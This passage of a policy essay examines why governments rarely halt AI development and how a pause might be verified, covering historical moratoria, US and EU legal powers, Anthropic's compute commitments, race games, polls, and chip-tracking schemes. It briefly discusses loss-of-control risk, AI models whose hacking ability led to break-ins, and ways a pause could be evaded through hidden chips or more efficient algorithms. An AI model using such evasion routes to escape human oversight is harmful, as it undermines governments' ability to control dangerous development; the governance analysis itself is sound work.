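| Germline editing | Potentially any well-equipped fertility laboratory | Low, though investors are now interested | Hard | Public funders, clinics and private investors | Still prohibited in most countries |
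| Human cloning | Few laboratories with the skill | Low | Hard before a birth | Public funders and clinics | Still prohibited in many countries |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Three governments | None, but high military value | Easy for large tests, hard for small underground ones | The three governments | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| GM crops, EU, 1998 | 15 member states and a few seed companies | High | Easy, since products need public approval | Private companies | New rules on labelling and tracing |

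Only the EU halted something that companies were already selling profitably elsewhere. It could do this because the companies needed its approval. Halts that depended on goodwill, such as those on recombinant DNA and nuclear tests, lasted less than three years. The bans on cloning and germline editing have lasted much longer, but hardly anyone had a strong reason to break them.

The ability to detect violations seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Officials had no good way to catch a secret experiment in recombinant DNA or embryo editing, yet known breaches are rare. Scientists usually want to publish their work, and those who want grants or a career have reason to follow the rules. The nuclear powers could not rely on such motives, so they argued for years about inspections.

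### How common is restraint?

Some researchers think the letter's short list understates how often people have held back from developing a technology. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes dozens of technologies that governments or inventors delayed or dropped. Governments considered or began about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, for example, and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage.

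Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that governments built and forget the ones that were never built. He adds that when people do hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume it would never have worked. His longer list has about 160 possible cases of restraint, though he says many need much more analysis.

Many of Maas's examples don't show the kind of restraint a moratorium requires. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to drivers who saw petrol cars as more masculine, but the electric cars' short range explains it at least as well. He acknowledges that concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure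 seems to have been decisive in only a few cases, and that several features which made restraint easier in the past are weaker or missing in AI.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, makes the stronger claim in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people commonly slow valuable technologies down out of caution, even when the caution is probably excessive. Her examples include nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering, human cloning, and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. US regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

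The strep A case shows that restraint can do harm, and that officials will sometimes keep it up for decades anyway. Grace also points out that many countries have held back from editing human embryos without any agreement between them, so a halt may not always need a treaty. But she presents her list as guesses about where progress has been drastically slower than it could have been, which is a much weaker result than a halt. Countries went on building nuclear power stations, for example, and American companies fracked on an enormous scale.

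AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It looks for cases where someone could have gained substantially from a technology but held back to avoid harming others. Recombinant DNA meets this test only in part, since the researchers were also protecting themselves. The EU's halt on GM crops is also hard to classify, because the companies that stood to gain were not the ones who chose to hold back. Germline editing fits better, because the children and their descendants would bear most of the risk.

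All these lists have a selection problem. AI Impacts searches for possible cases of restraint and then chooses a promising one to study. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it cannot show how often attempts at restraint succeed, because nobody has counted the failures. If all of Maas's 160 cases were genuine, the success rate would be 80% if people had seriously considered restraint 200 times, but 1% if they had considered it 16,000 times. The 160 may be too low because, as Maas points out, some projects have been forgotten, but failed calls for restraint are also easy to forget.

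A fairer count would cover all the technologies that informed people wanted to stop, whether or not they were stopped. One is the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime work on the atomic bomb, advised the US government not to develop it. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb two months earlier, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

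## Why are broad moratoria on AI rare?

Rivalry is an often-cited reason for the lack of a general halt on AI, but only one of several possible reasons. Truman similarly went ahead with the hydrogen bomb largely because he feared the Soviet Union would build one anyway. Governments may also lack the legal power to impose a halt, a workable definition of what to stop, or public support. The money at stake is enormous, and people still disagree about the danger.

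### Legal power

Officials can use existing law to stop one company's AI product within days, but no American regulator has a similar power to make every developer stop training large models. Export controls restrict what foreigners receive, so they give officials little control over a model that an American company trains and keeps in the United States.

A president could try to use emergency powers to impose a moratorium. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions only where there is a foreign interest, and a training run on an American company's own computers may not involve one. President Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to report large training runs relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies. A court would probably accept that law more readily as a basis for demanding reports than for forbidding production.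 In 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

Financial regulators can do even less. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can delay a company's sale of shares but cannot block it on the grounds that the business is dangerous, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. Its author wants Congress to require a federal licence before any frontier developer sells shares to the public. The licence would include a power to pause training that no computing contract could override. Nuclear power is a precedent for licensing a whole industry from the start. When Congress opened it to private companies in 1954, it let them operate only under federal licence.

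Congress could impose a moratorium through its power over interstate commerce, but developers would probably challenge it in court. They could argue that code and the text a model produces are speech. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that computer code is speech, but let the government restrict what code does if the restriction did not burden much more speech than necessary. A halt on all training runs above a certain size would apply regardless of what text the models might produce, which would help the government's case. Judges might still ask why Congress could not require safety tests instead.

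Developers could also demand compensation for lost property. In 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court held that 32 months of building moratoria around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Courts would probably not require it for a short halt that left companies free to use their chips for other work, but they would be more likely to require it for an indefinite one.

In the EU, the Commission can order one provider at a time to restrict or withdraw a model. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a general halt to training would need new legislation. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, scientific research and the freedom to run a business. Any limit on these rights must be proportionate, meaning that it serves its purpose and no milder measure would work as well.

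EU courts allow precautionary bans. In 2002 they upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed before anyone had proved that it endangered people. The judges said, however, that a purely hypothetical risk would not be enough. The incidents of 2026 would make a halt on AI easier to defend by that standard.

A lack of legal powers can't fully explain why broad moratoria are rare, because legislatures can create those powers, as several did for facial recognition and AI toys. In June 2026 Amodei asked, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for a federal power to block the release of models that pose unacceptable risks, and compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Three months later Sanders and Casar proposed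 a much stricter law, which has not passed. The need for a statute slows a general halt, but most politicians have not tried to pass one.

### What to stop

People use much the same AI methods to recommend films, detect tumours and forecast the weather. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. This broad definition suits a law that then sorts systems by risk, but a halt based on it would also stop work on spam filters.

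A narrow definition can miss new designs. In September 2024 OpenAI began releasing models that work through a problem at length before they answer, which improves their results. A threshold of training compute doesn't count the computation a model does for each answer, so a developer could make its systems more capable without crossing it. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that frontier training may not always need so many chips. One of their open research questions is what governments could use besides chips and security.

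Amodei's June proposal uses a compute threshold only to decide which models need testing. Outside testers would look for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the threshold covered a harmless model, the developer would lose the time and money spent on testing. Under a moratorium, the same mistake would stop the model, so a moratorium needs a more accurate definition than a testing rule.

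Lawmakers have dealt with imperfect definitions before, as San Francisco's supervisors did when they amended their ban on facial recognition. A threshold that covered only the largest training runs would leave nearly all everyday uses unaffected. Developers would have little time to design systems that fall outside the definition during a six-month halt, so the definition matters much more for a long one.

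### The money at stake

Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public show how much a frontier developer now commits in advance. The company expects to spend at least $518 billion over a decade on computing from six partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. It either cannot cancel about 80% of that spending or must pay it whether or not it uses the computers. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company told investors. Anthropic may spend up to $84.5 billion with Elon Musk's xAI, but it can cancel most of that with 90 days' notice.

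Other published totals are higher because they count different things. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9 billion for long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due through 2030. MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that this figure includes potential spending and does not measure fixed liabilities.

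Earlier moratoria put far less money at risk. The most expensive was probably the EU's halt on GM crops, which American farm groups said cost them about $300 million a year in lost maize exports. The part of the $518 billion that Anthropic cannot avoid comes to about $41 billion a year, almost 140 times as much before adjusting for inflation. The comparison shows only the difference in scale, because one figure is lost sales and the other is committed spending.

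A short pause might still cost Anthropic less than these figures suggest. In the first half of 2026 it spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A halt to training would idle some of that capacity, but Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply. It could use many of the idle chips to serve them, and it keeps about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers.

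A halt of several years would be a much bigger problem. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. That is more than twice the company's annual revenue at its spring 2026 rate. Anthropic therefore has to grow a great deal to pay for these deals, and it probably needs better models to do so.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot to lose often defeats a large group in which each member has only a little to gain. Suppose a moratorium would cost five companies $20 billion each and give 340 million Americans extra safety worth $1,000 each. The public's total gain of $340 billion would exceed the companies' total loss of $100 billion. But each company could justify spending billions on lobbying, whereas one citizen could spend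 $1,000 without changing the result. She would also get the extra safety if others campaigned for it, so she has little reason to join in.

Anthropic's sale of shares may strengthen the opposition to a halt. The sale could raise as much as $100 billion, and reports have valued the company at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The Common Dreams piece predicts that pension and index funds will buy the shares, which would give tens of millions of households an interest in opposing a slowdown. Most of those households would own very little of the company, so by Olson's reasoning they would not lobby much either. Employees and large investors are more likely to lobby.

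Concentrated industries sometimes fail to stop a moratorium. Data centre developers lost in New York, where people living near proposed sites also had a lot at stake. Seed companies lost in Europe, but many of the people who lost money because of that halt were American farmers, who could not vote there. In the United States, by contrast, the leading AI companies are domestic employers and investors with easy access to politicians.

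### No agreed danger

Regulators often act after an accident, but people who want a general halt on AI are mostly trying to prevent something that has not happened. Amodei calls this an example of the Collingridge dilemma: people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the main dangers. By June 2026 he thought the risks were "clearly here", mainly because of how well Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could hack.

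The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer might have been the accident needed to prompt a broad moratorium. Both companies stopped some of their own work in response, but Congress had still not agreed on any AI safety legislation by early October, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

The incidents do not seem to have changed public opinion much either. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that CNA reports, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, about the same share as in August 2025. In February 2026, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In September, 64% told the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC it was developing too fast, according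 to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). These last two polls offered different answer options, so comparing them could miss a small change but probably not a large one.

One reason may be that these were computer break-ins, which didn't noticeably affect most people's lives. The companies also found and repaired specific faults. People who already feared losing control of AI could see the Hugging Face attack as a warning, while others could see it as a security failure that OpenAI had dealt with.

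Biologists halted a few experiments in 1974 without waiting for an accident, but people will probably demand stronger evidence of danger before they give up more than that.

### Two versions of the race

Two simple games show how competition can prevent a pause. In both, two developers or governments each choose to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are illustrative, and higher numbers are better for the player.

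| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 4 |
| You race while your rival pauses | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| You pause while your rival races | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that your rival pauses. In the prisoner's dilemma, pausing gets you 3p points on average, and racing gets you 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Racing therefore always gets you one point more, even if you are certain that your rival will pause. So both players race and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

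In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together. If p is the chance that the other player pauses, pausing is worth 4p here, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Pausing is at least as good as racing once p reaches one half, so the players need enough trust in each other but no punishment or reward. More rivals make that trust harder to reach. If one company that keeps racing is enough to spoil the pause, and a company has five rivals that decide independently, each rival must be about 87% likely to pause before the chance that all five do reaches one half.

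The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ in whether a player would rather race alone or have everyone pause. A player who expects the winner to control the technology will probably want to race alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who thinks the winner may lose control of its own AI is more likely to want everyone to pause, as in the stag hunt.

Company leaders mostly talk as if they were in a stag hunt. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause if everyone else joined. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will slow down only with the rest of the industry. He writes that Anthropic also tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it does not automate AI research. Microsoft's Satya Nadella talks differently. He supports independent safety evaluators but wants companies to "accelerate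 and spread the benefits of AI", according to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

Such statements are weak evidence, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma also wants the others to pause and has good reason to promise to join them. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence because the companies gave something up, though both delays were short. Amodei's position also seems to depend on who the rival is. He wants American companies to slow down together, but his insistence on staying ahead of authoritarian states is closer to how a player would act in a prisoner's dilemma with China.

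The American and Chinese governments sound more like players in a prisoner's dilemma. Common Dreams reports that after his September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump justified refusing to cooperate further on AI by saying that a country in the lead does not "open it up to each other". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused American companies of fearmongering, and China has no plans to slow down, according to White. But China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party. If other Chinese leaders share that fear, they may care less about winning the race than Guo's comments suggest.

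A pause fails if even one of two rival governments faces a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that it does better by racing whatever the other does. That government will race, and the other then has to race too, even if it would have preferred a joint pause.

Even so, players who meet repeatedly can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player pauses as long as the other does, but races forever once the other breaks the pause. The player who breaks it gains one point in that round (4 instead of 3) but loses two in every later round (1 instead of 3). If a player values each round at a fraction d of the one before, the later losses add up to 2d/(1 − d). They outweigh the gain when d is more than one third, so players don't need to care very much about the future to keep pausing.

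The threat of punishment can hold rivals to a moratorium only if they can detect a breach and will have later chances to punish it. The three nuclear powers that stopped testing in 1958 could expect the arms race to continue for years. A government that believes one breakthrough in AI could give it a permanent lead has much less reason to fear punishment.

### Would the public support a pause?

In July and August 2025 the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 American adults about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". According to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and the rest were unsure. Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed the idea but gave them no argument against it, which probably increased support.

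Support for a pause is lower when pollsters offer a milder option. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI regulation, asked likely voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, and 66% chose the standards while 21% chose the ban (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The sample came from opt-in online panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points (*AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026).

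Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad reports that in the same poll 30% wanted to pause development of powerful AI until people could assess its safety, and 47% wanted to slow it down.

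| Poll | People asked | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | For or against a temporary pause | 67% for, 16% against |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | A national sample | Pause, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 30%, 47%, 14% and 5% |

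The polls are compatible because most Americans would accept a pause, but many of them would prefer to slow AI down or regulate it. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in September 2026 also found that people wanted slower development but very few wanted to stop it completely.

Voters also care about rivalry with China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China on AI, although 81% put safety ahead of staying in the lead. In a Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. A president who negotiated a global pause could therefore expect opposition from many Republican voters.

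Public demand for a halt to AI may be as strong as demand for the moratoria that politicians have passed. About two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and a similar share favoured a pause in the Verasight poll. Yet New York has halted large data centres, while no state or country has halted AI training. People may feel more strongly about a data centre proposed near them, but local authorities can also withhold permits for it.

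### Which causes fit the record best?

The failed proposals cannot be compared with a general halt on AI development, because none exists. The ranking below is therefore a judgement about which causes best explain why governments stop individual products and sectors but not AI development as a whole.

| Cause, best fit first | Single products | Sectors | Whole jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cost | One company loses some sales | Industries keep most of their business | Developers could lose the growth that their spending depends on |
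| 2. Competition | Domestic rivals carry on | Little effect on the race | The country could lose its lead |
| 3. No agreed danger | A specific fault | Harm that has occurred or seems close | Mostly a forecast |
| 4. Legal power | Existing law is enough | Existing permits or a new law | A new law and probably a court case |
| 5. Definition | The order names the product | Drafters can usually correct mistakes | Difficult, but a threshold helps |
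| 6. Lack of public demand | Officials rarely need it | Often strong | Most people would accept a pause, but fewer prefer one |

Cost is the strongest explanation because it also accounts for differences among the halts that did happen. Governments have mostly halted activities that companies could give up without endangering their main business, and the one big exception, the EU's halt on GM crops, imposed much of its cost on foreigners. Competition is a close second. It explains why the leading countries hold back, but does little to explain why sector moratoria tend to be inexpensive. The two also reinforce each other, since a company that pauses alone loses customers as well as time.

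The lack of an agreed danger would have ranked higher as an explanation before 2026. The incidents that summer gave governments their best evidence yet, and they still did not order a halt. Limits on legal power mainly explain why officials can stop a chatbot in days but would need months or years to stop an industry. Defining what a moratorium covers is a real problem, but lawmakers passed sector moratoria despite it. Public opinion is the weakest explanation, because politicians who wanted a pause could already point to majority support for one in 2025.

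## Could a pause be checked and enforced?

Rivals can punish a breach only if they detect it. The signatories of the 2023 letter asked for a "verifiable" pause but didn't say how anyone would check that others were complying. According to Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), Anthropic warned when it raised the idea of a coordinated pause in June 2026 that AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, who has helped design a pause, is more optimistic. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, he says that cheating on the scale needed to advance the frontier would be like stealing the Louvre's whole Renaissance collection instead of one painting. Both may be right, because a small training run is much easier to hide than a large one.

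### Why most proposals count computation

A halt on training has to apply before a model exists, so inspectors cannot enforce it by testing finished models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests also miss dangers nobody has thought to look for. Governments can measure compute in advance, and they can restrict it because training needs specialised chips that very few companies know how to make.

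*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes how few companies AI chip production depends on. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the step that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Factories for frontier chips are currently too large and complex for anyone to build in secret. Even companies working openly need years to add capacity, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026).

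A handful of governments could therefore cut off the supply of new chips. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) argues that people can stop AI but need to target the chips to do it. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to control, and how much harder depends on the size of the training runs that inspectors have to catch.

### How many chips a training run needs

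Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. Dividing a training run's compute by that number gives the number of chips needed to finish it in 90 days. The power figures below assume 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling.

| Training run | Operations | H100 chips needed for 90 days | Power |
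|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3, from xAI (estimate) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 148,000 | 220 megawatts |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6,400 | 10 megawatts |
| Threshold in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 5 megawatts |
| Cap in the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.5 megawatts |

A training run like Grok-3's would be very hard to hide because it needs a huge building and a power supply that the grid operator would know about. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, at a site in Texas larger than Central Park.

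The 320 chips needed for a training run at the MIRI cap would cost about $10 million at 2025 prices and fit in an ordinary commercial building. Satellite images and electricity bills would probably not reveal them, so inspectors would need to know where almost all the world's AI chips were, including small batches.

Setting the cap higher would make checking easier but leave less time to react. *AI Breakout Time* argues that each new model helps developers build the next, so going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous ability takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. Anyone who broke a pause with a high cap would therefore have less progress left to make and would make it faster.

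### The draft agreement from MIRI

In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues deal with the small size of a forbidden run by bringing nearly all AI chips under supervision:

1. The United States and China form an executive council, which other countries can join later, and a technical body coordinates the inspections. Each of the two can also use its own intelligence services to check on the other.
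2. Member countries find the existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They move the chips to monitored data centres. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s anywhere else.
3. Officials track new chips from the factory so that none go to unmonitored sites.
4. Inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. At first they need constant physical access. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some of the visits.
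5. Training above 10²⁴ operations is illegal. Developers need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and can do smaller runs freely.
6. Governments prohibit research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. They check compliance partly by interviewing researchers.
7. Members respond to violations with sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and disrupt dangerous projects if those fail.

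At the rate used in the table, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only 18 days to reach 10²². The limit on small clusters would therefore protect the ban much better than it would protect the approval rule.

The ban is strict enough that nobody could train a new model with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could still use these existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model requires. They think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that new methods of developing AI could weaken it.

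### The Compute Pause Button

Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that relies more on the chips themselves. It would combine technical controls, a system for tracing chips, and laws to support both.

Manufacturers would build limits into the hardware. A chip could cap the operations it contributes to a run, or work only with a fixed group of other chips. It could also need a licence to operate, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an authority could withhold the licence signal if someone diverted the chip to an unauthorised country.

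A global registry would record who owned each chip, and sellers would have to check their customers' identities, much as banks do. Governments would control exports and could limit factories' output of advanced chips.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to income tax. Legislators set the rates, employers withhold the tax from wages, and auditors later look for evasion. In the same way, governments would set a compute threshold, the chips would block most violations automatically, and inspectors would look for the rest. An expert panel would revise the threshold regularly, lowering it when developers matched an earlier model's performance with less compute.

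Some of these mechanisms are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that chips with built-in limits on networking do not yet exist, and that new hardware takes years to design and even longer to replace what is already in use. A government that wanted to pause next year would have to rely mainly on registries and inspections.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. The pause would stop frontier training for about ten years by changing which chips factories make. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, conclude in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that such a pause is feasible and sustainable.

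The United States and China would each agree to pause if it could verify that the other was pausing too. Factories would then stop making chips capable of training frontier models. Governments would register existing chips and check that nobody was using them for training. Fithian expects most owners to be easy to find, because businesses report expensive equipment to tax authorities to deduct its cost.

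Factories would switch to "inference-only" chips, which run finished models efficiently but restrict the operations that training requires. Governments could also require these chips to run only models that had passed safety tests. As the new chips arrived, owners would phase out the old ones. Scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared research at internationally supervised sites.

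Manufacturers could go further and build an approved model's weights into the chip's circuits. Such chips already exist, but few companies want them because a better model soon comes out. During a pause, the model would stay current for years. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), which is about making AI cheaper to run, not pausing it, describes a way to encode weights in a chip's metal wiring that makes such chips economically viable for models as large as today's. It adds that the method removes only part of the cost of running a model.

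The transition is the weakest part of the plan. Replacing the old chips with the new ones could take years, and until then the pause would depend on inspecting the old ones. Fithian says the tools for that are still in development. AI companies already cannot get enough chips, so stopping production before the replacements were ready would worsen the shortage.

China might object as well, because a halt on chip production would preserve the American advantage. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites estimates that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, and Huawei the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000. China's smaller stock should, however, be easier to count.

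The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much simpler national rule requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. The group sees this as a stopgap until better rules are ready. It needs no new hardware, but it would reassure China only if Chinese inspectors could check it.

### Better algorithms and longer thinking

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that now takes 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations would then fit under a cap of 10²⁴ in about five and a half years at the slowest rate, or a year and a half at the fastest. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would then have to find ever smaller groups of chips.

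The same arithmetic makes a ten-year pause look hard to enforce. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three every year, a run that took 100,000 chips at the start would need only two after ten years. If it fell by a factor of 1.5, the run would need about 1,700. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge in Mint that the length of the pause depends on gains in efficiency. A halt on large runs might slow those gains, but probably not enough unless research were also limited.

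Those limits are much harder to verify than limits on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using software to scan everything people type into AI models, and everything the models produce, for signs of forbidden research. This would work only on monitored chips, and because running a model takes relatively few chips, inspectors would have to monitor virtually all of them to be confident. Barnett thinks it helps that few people can advance the frontier, because a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret project unnoticed. That advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

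Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, and GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warn that reasoning models could also undermine compute thresholds. The hardwired pause may be the most vulnerable to this problem, because factories would produce many chips for running existing models. Still, a model that needed enormous computing power to become dangerous would probably have to run in a large data centre, where inspectors could monitor it.

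### Hidden chips and the power of inspectors

No count of existing chips will be complete. If inspectors missed one in 10,000 of the chips that the United States is expected to produce in 2026, they would miss about 690. That is more than twice the number of H100s needed for a run at the MIRI cap, and each B300 is considerably faster than an H100. For a hidden run to use 100,000 such chips, inspectors would have to miss about one in 70. A census could therefore miss some chips and still prevent new frontier models, but it would have to be almost perfect to enforce a cap of 10²⁴.

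Military sites make a full count even less likely. Barnett notes that even an honest government may have to prove to its rivals that its bases contain no large stock of AI chips. If the rivals did not trust the monitoring equipment, the last resort would be to switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that they are off. This would be convincing but would also end the benefits of using the models.

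Inspectors would learn a great deal about the companies and armed forces they visited. AI companies already withhold some information from the evaluators embedded in their offices, and governments would guard military secrets more closely. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information.

An authority that can refuse to license a chip can also shut down a critic's AI system or an entire country's. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would at first hold most of that power, although every other country would have to comply. The hardwired pause would also give the developers of approved models a protected market, and Eichengreen and colleagues warn that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them. Courts, appeals and published criteria would limit such abuse, but a fair process might take too long to stop a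 violation.

### Would there be time to respond?

Detecting a violation is useful only if other countries can still respond. The United States could respond to the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961 by resuming its own. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan in which the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. It finds that the agreement lasts only while each side has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

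That time gets shorter if both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If a country's capacity kept growing at that rate for five years, it would become about 119 times larger. A forbidden run that would have occupied all the country's chips for a year at the start of the pause would then take about three days, which is too short for sanctions to do much.

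An advantage of the hardwired pause is that any chips countries added would be of little use for training. The MIRI draft lets chip production continue, so it depends on inspectors quickly noticing when someone diverts a monitored data centre to training.

### The closing window

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. He lists 15 ways this could happen and judges five almost impossible to reverse. Two are advances in knowledge (better algorithms and new methods of developing AI). The other three are developing a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing it, and releasing AI that can act autonomously. Governments would also struggle to recover if chips spread too widely to track, but they could more easily reduce the influence of AI companies or reverse a refusal to accept inspectors.

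Barnett wants governments to be able to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it, because he thinks it would be much harder to control afterward. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even if a government deleted a dangerous model, it could not prove to others that no copies remained. Officials would have to monitor even small groups of chips, which Barnett thinks might be prohibitively difficult.

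He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself or substantially help develop one that could. He assumes that existing models do not meet this definition, so people could keep using them during a halt. That assumption was already doubtful by the end of 2026, given Astra's hacking ability and how AI was helping Anthropic improve its models. If these models qualify, a halt would come too late to prevent all dangerous models, but stopping more capable ones could still reduce the danger.

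It is possible that nobody will recognise the point of no return when it comes, so Barnett recommends acting early and cautiously. To remain able to restrain AI development, governments would have to be able to bring large groups of chips into monitored data centres and track new chips. They would need monitoring methods that rivals trust, and ways to restrict research that makes compute thresholds less effective. They would also have to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models in the meantime.

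Barnett says his recommendations would cost relatively little today. That is plausible for a chip registry, but less so for limits on research or training. A registry would also help a government that only wanted to slow AI down, because the government would still need to know who was training what.

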